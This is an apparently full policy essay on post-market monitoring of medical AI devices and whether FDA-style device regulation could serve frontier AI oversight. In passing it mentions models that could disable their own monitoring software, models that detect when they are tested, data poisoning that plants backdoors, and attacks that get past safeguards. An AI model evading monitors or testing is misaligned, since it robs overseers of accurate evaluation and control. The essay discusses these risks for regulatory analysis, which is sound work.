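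Monitoring the output is even easier, because the hospital only has to count alerts. But alert counts are a very poor guide to missed cases when a disease is rare. Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. At 1 percent prevalence, it flags 5.85 percent of people. If its sensitivity falls from 90 to 85 percent, it flags 5.80 percent. To detect that difference with the same statistical test, a hospital would have to screen about 1.4 million people, over 50 times as many as with confirmed diagnoses.

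Alert counts are much better at detecting a model that suddenly starts raising too many alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The Epic model's daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 percent. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

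A committee that oversees clinical AI at the University of Michigan acted on this kind of signal. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The committee had the authority to stop the alerts and didn't need to wait for a full set of confirmed diagnoses. Hospital monitoring succeeded in this case, although a change as abrupt as a pandemic is about the easiest kind to spot. The same hospital needed a research project with confirmed diagnoses to find out that the model missed most cases of sepsis.

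A hospital can also track how often its clinicians disagree with the tool. A radiologist's report usually arrives long before a final diagnosis, so a rise in disagreements gives an early warning. The method misses any error that the clinician and the tool both make, and clinicians who rely too heavily on the tool will repeat more of its errors.

The think tank Paragon Health Institute proposes periodically revalidating devices on existing test data. This can catch a faulty update or a tampered model but not drift, because a locked model gives the same results on old scans even when the hospital's patients change. Paragon would combine these tests with registries that pool performance data from many health systems. The registries could detect drift, provided hospitals also supply confirmed diagnoses.

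None of these averages will reveal an attacker who targets a few patients. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity misses about 2,000 of 20,000 bleeds a year, and chance alone can easily move that number up or down by 80. If an attacker hides the bleeds of five chosen patients, sensitivity falls by less than 0.03 percentage points. Investigators would have to examine individual cases for signs of tampering, and routine monitoring gives them no reason to do so.

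### What FDA has asked for

In September 2025 FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) says that makers mostly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". FDA asked about methods that clinics already use at scale, including which data clinics collect, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define a decline in performance and respond to it. These basic questions suggest that FDA didn't yet have a standard method to recommend.

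Babic and colleagues had already suggested that makers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results, partly by attacking their own models. These reports would be more useful than isolated complaints, but makers can report only the changes they know about. The researchers concede this limit for shifts in the mix of patients.

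The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. In August 2026, FDA asked in its discussion paper on generative AI devices whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

That exchange could be reasonable for a brain-scan tool if hospitals confirm each diagnosis within days and share the results. It would be much riskier for a cancer-screening tool whose mistakes take a year to surface, because patients would face that uncertainty in the meantime.

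FDA also asked how makers of generative devices could detect another company's updates to the underlying model, and gave contracts and technical controls as examples. The question still mostly concerns future products, since none of the devices on FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist.

FDA has not committed to any of this. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

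More monitoring would also need more people to study the results. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 scientists in the FDA unit that specialised in testing medical AI were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Their work included checking whether a device's performance got worse over time. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI-enabled devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. The health department says FDA is still recruiting AI experts and applies the same rigorous standards to these devices as to any other product.

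## What device regulation offers the oversight of general-purpose AI

Lawyers and policy researchers have been proposing an "FDA for AI" for nearly a decade. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026. Most of the recent proposals concern general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as writing code and answering medical questions. They focus especially on the most capable of these models, known as frontier models.

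Supporters usually have FDA's review of new drugs in mind. The agency's review of devices is a closer comparison in some ways, because it already deals with software, attackers and products that change after sale.

### The case for borrowing from FDA

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse.

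Tutt gives three reasons not to leave the oversight of algorithms to courts and the market. Buyers can't judge such complex products without expert help. An algorithm's harm is hard to trace to a responsible person, so lawsuits come too late. And an algorithm that drives a car or runs a power grid can do grave damage quickly. Tutt also wants one agency instead of several, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could reach different conclusions about it.

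Tutt also draws on FDA's history. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave FDA the power to review drugs before sale. In the early 1960s FDA was still delaying approval of thalidomide when the drug's link to birth defects emerged, and Congress then tightened the rules on clinical trials. Tutt expects the same pattern of crisis and response with algorithms unless Congress acts sooner.

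However, the 1937 disaster is an easy case for review before sale, because FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was deadly and a basic animal test would have revealed the danger. Nobody has a comparably simple test for whether a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares general-purpose AI models with FDA's highest-risk class of devices. The institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous. It attributes much of FDA's success to requiring developers to prove that their products are safe and effective, and to the agency's wide access to information throughout development.

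Much of the institute's argument is about where to put the approval gate. A gate works best once a regulator can identify a risk but before the risk has spread. The institute gives the example of criminals using GPT-4 to write phishing code. That ability might have emerged in training and spread through a leaked model, a public chatbot or another company's product. If a regulator examines only finished products, many companies may already be using the flawed model. The institute therefore recommends one gate for the model and, in high-risk areas, another for each product built on it.

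It also lists drawbacks. High compliance costs could leave only large companies in the market, and regulators may depend on industry for expertise. About a quarter of FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings, so its methods may miss a general model's unexpected abilities.

### Doubts about an FDA for AI

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the idea "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. AI Now, an American research group, studied drugs rather than devices. It agrees that FDA's greatest power is controlling who can enter the market. A drug company that can't sell without approval has a strong reason to produce evidence, whereas a large technology company can budget for fines. Over time, scientists and the public also learned a great deal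 about how drugs work because of FDA's demands for evidence. AI Now thinks regulators should aim for the same result with AI, whose developers have little incentive to be open.

AI Now thinks the FDA's approach suits finished products better than the models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a particular product does its job safely, but to check the underlying model it would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation instead, because financial regulators deal with risks that spread through a whole system.

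AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute seem to disagree about the gate partly because they have different harms in mind. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends on how an employer uses it, so a regulator should test the hiring product. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability before anyone builds a product on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's principles divide the work in much this way.

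Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, offer the most detailed criticism. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of FDA drug regulation. The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. The threat of refusal makes companies test more carefully, and the tests give the regulator grounds to refuse. They argue that approval regulation works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI may not yet meet.

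First, the regulator needs to know what it is approving. A drug molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. A developer or customer can train a general-purpose model further or connect it to new tools, and it may then behave quite differently. It isn't clear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

The regulator also needs a way to measure the risk. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can detect and count the cases, but catastrophic risk from AI has no established indicators. Developers use red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find harmful behaviour, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

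Finally, the regulator must be able to catch companies that break the rules. A drug company would struggle to hide a product that doctors prescribe and insurers pay for. An AI developer could train a model in secret or move abroad, although the computing power that frontier models need might reveal the training. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider these obstacles permanent and expect better tests and lighter forms of regulation to help.

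Other critics oppose the idea in principle. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing*, Thierer and Chilson warn that requiring approval would lead to technological stagnation. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech may amount to unconstitutional censorship in advance, and argues for voluntary testing and shared standards instead. The constitutional objection seems stronger against a regulator that judges a model's political answers than against one that tests whether a model can break into a computer network.

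### How frontier models are overseen in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

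The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

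Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November.

| Arrangement | Main requirement | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards | The developer |
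| Laws in three US states | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | The developer; no state approves models before release |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | The European Commission, but it does not approve models before release |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders access and let them publish findings | The developer |
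| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Assess risks, allow outside testing, and wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one | The government |

### Judging what an attacker could do

Device regulation offers a partial answer to the problem of measuring risk. FDA can't estimate how often someone will attack an infusion pump, so it asks makers how easily someone could. Similarly, a regulator of frontier models could have testers measure how much skill, time and access a person needs to get dangerous help from a model, rather than guess how many people want to make a biological weapon. If specialists needed two hours to get past the safeguards before an improvement and 60 hours afterwards, the regulator would have evidence that the improvement worked.

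A result that is acceptable for a device might be unacceptable for a general-purpose model. To attack a pacemaker, someone has to get within radio range of one patient, but anyone with an account can try to misuse a chatbot. If one person in ten million were willing to spend 60 hours trying, a service with a billion users would have 100 such people.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect. An attacker with a private copy can try attacks as often as they like without the developer noticing, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't patch that copy. Measured resistance to attack can also become outdated quickly, because Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

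Exploitability is also of little use for assessing a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because there may be no attacker whose effort testers can measure. They can still examine what the model is able to do, such as whether it could disable the software that monitors it. Like FDA's approach, this emphasizes what is possible over how often it happens, but testers would need different experiments.

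### Connecting safety and security

FDA's practice of keeping safety and security assessments separate but linked would transfer well to general-purpose AI, but the security assessment of a frontier model has to start during development. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug abandoned during development usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal and use an AI model that its developer never released.

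The two assessments would affect each other much as they do for a device. A developer might rely on software that monitors conversations on its own servers and blocks dangerous requests. That control disappears if a thief runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. The more dangerous the model's abilities, the better the protection against theft needs to be. Security measures can also interfere with safety work. Evaluators need deep access to find problems, but every extra person with access gives a thief another way in. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends giving different evaluators different levels of access.

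Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce those risks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. In the United States, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to test their defences regularly.

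### Approving changes and waiting between models

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) would suit minor updates to a general-purpose model. A developer could agree in advance on tests for a stricter safety filter or support for another language, then release each update that passed. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly recommends that developers document and share the modifications they plan or can foresee.

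The method is much less suitable for the next generation of a model. FDA's hypothetical feeding-tube software needed a new application to add collapsed-lung detection, even though the detection was accurate. A much more capable general model may gain many new abilities at once, including some its developer didn't expect, so nobody can list them all in a plan.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a bounded change when AI helps make it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes AI that makes a limited improvement from AI that improves the process for making further improvements. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks whether a ban on the second kind would cover a coding agent that improves the software used for training, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

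Amodei's November proposal would instead require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The developer wouldn't have to predict the new model's abilities, and evaluators would have time to look for them. But a wait sets no standard for the model to meet, so it helps only if someone tests the model during that time and can act on the results.

The wait also depends on what "much stronger" means. If the rule applied to a model at least 20 percent stronger than the last one on some agreed measure, a developer could release a series of models, each 15 percent stronger than the one before. After five steps the newest would be about twice as strong as the first, without triggering the wait. Device regulators face the same problem with small losses of accuracy, and FDA's remedy is to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous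 one. That would work here too, with each new model also compared with the last one that had gone through the full wait.

Developers can slow down without a law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. A company that delays training alone risks falling behind its rivals, which is a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

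### Inventories, incident reports and withdrawals

FDA's software bill of materials (SBOM) would transfer only in part to general-purpose AI. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training content and to give information to companies that build on the model. AI Now considers clear documentation of base models and their training data a minimum requirement. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants companies to tell users which model a product relies on. With that information, a hospital could check whether its letter-writing tool was affected if researchers found a way around the safeguards of a widely used model.

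A maker can check an SBOM against known software flaws, but a list of training datasets doesn't show which data gave a model a dangerous ability. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, and a list of datasets would be unlikely to reveal them.

AI developers' duties after release have begun to resemble those of device makers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline the EU sets for most serious device incidents. The California deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also keeps records that many device makers lack, and it can search them for misuse. Developers have no such records when someone uses a downloaded model to plan a crime.

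The developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far more quickly than Abbott could update pacemakers in hundreds of thousands of patients, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

FDA's experience with drugs shows the risk of postponing important tests until after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. AI Now finds that FDA has much less influence over a product once it is on the market.

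Evaluators inside a company can find problems earlier, and frontier AI may be ahead of device regulation here, since FDA doesn't normally station inspectors with makers. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. These arrangements are small compared with bank supervision. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Those examiners oversee a much larger industry, but they do so with legal powers rather than at a company's invitation.

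### The power to refuse

The FDA can reject a device because the maker hasn't supplied enough evidence, without proving that the device is dangerous. Frontier AI oversight has no full equivalent of this power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to release one.

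The American government has preferred voluntary review. In July 2026 it was reportedly close to completing a framework for evaluating advanced models before release (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). It was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it would be truly voluntary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described a possible alternative, a body like FINRA, which is funded by industry and regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

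Amodei's June essay proposes a power closer to FDA's, though it follows the example of aviation. Qualified outsiders would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. The November outline would also let the government block risky training.

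Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford testing requirements that might ruin smaller ones. But it is a better argument for independent testers and a high size threshold than for denying the government the power to refuse approval, which it could use against Anthropic too.

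Copying FDA wouldn't remove this problem. AI Now cites an estimate that industry fees paid for 65 percent of the agency's work in 2022. FDA negotiates with companies over how to use the fees and reports back on whether it met its deadlines.

### Where the analogy fails

The risk assessment of a device starts from its intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Tutt's test, that an algorithm must be safe and effective for its intended use, has the same problem. Amodei's list of four dangers avoids it, because testers can look for those dangers whatever people use the model for. Harms outside the list, such as bad medical advice, would be left to other regulators, but many of those harms fall outside device law when a chatbot's maker disclaims medical use.

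It is also hard to weigh benefits against risks without an intended use. FDA might accept a dangerous device if it is intended for patients who would otherwise die. A general-purpose model may help one user write a letter and another attack a power station, and no clinical trial can establish how much of the first benefit would justify the second risk.

The evidence also differs, because a maker can compare a brain-scan tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses but can't wait for several catastrophes to measure how often a general-purpose model causes them. To be 95 percent confident that a model causes fewer than one catastrophe in ten billion conversations, testers would need about 30 billion conversations without a catastrophe. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day could still cause one every ten days on average.

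Testers therefore have to measure something else, such as whether a model can complete the steps needed for a cyberattack. FDA similarly often approves drugs based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model's score on a safety test predicts a catastrophe that has never happened.

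Unlike medical devices, some general-purpose models also detect when they are being tested, according to recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models.

### How device regulation developed

Supporters of an FDA for AI can reply that device regulation also began without good tests or clear categories. Carpenter and Ezell estimate that it took at least half a century to develop. Congress gave FDA broad power to review devices before sale only in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive intrauterine device, had injured thousands of women. In the 1980s, software faults caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, some fatal. The EU replaced its older device laws after a French company whose quality system had been certified by a notified body sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

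FDA also started with weaker powers over drugs. The 1906 law let the government act against products already on sale but gave it no general power to approve drugs before they were sold. Better statistics and clinical trials came later, partly because regulators needed them. On this view, an AI regulator could begin with incident reports and compulsory tests, then set stricter conditions for release as it learned which results mattered. Carpenter and Ezell add that countries don't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once less demanding than American regulation, but many observers now think it is stricter.

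Lawmakers sometimes act before anyone dies. Congress passed section 524B in 2022 without a known case of an attacker harming a patient through a flaw in a device. But this was 14 years after Halperin and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a defibrillator deliver a shock. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that learned at that pace would always be studying models no longer in use.

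Gradual learning also requires that people can recover from mistakes. The Dalkon Shield seriously injured women, but doctors could stop using it and Congress could change the law. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, which would be a reason to introduce strict rules before regulators have fully learned how to write them.
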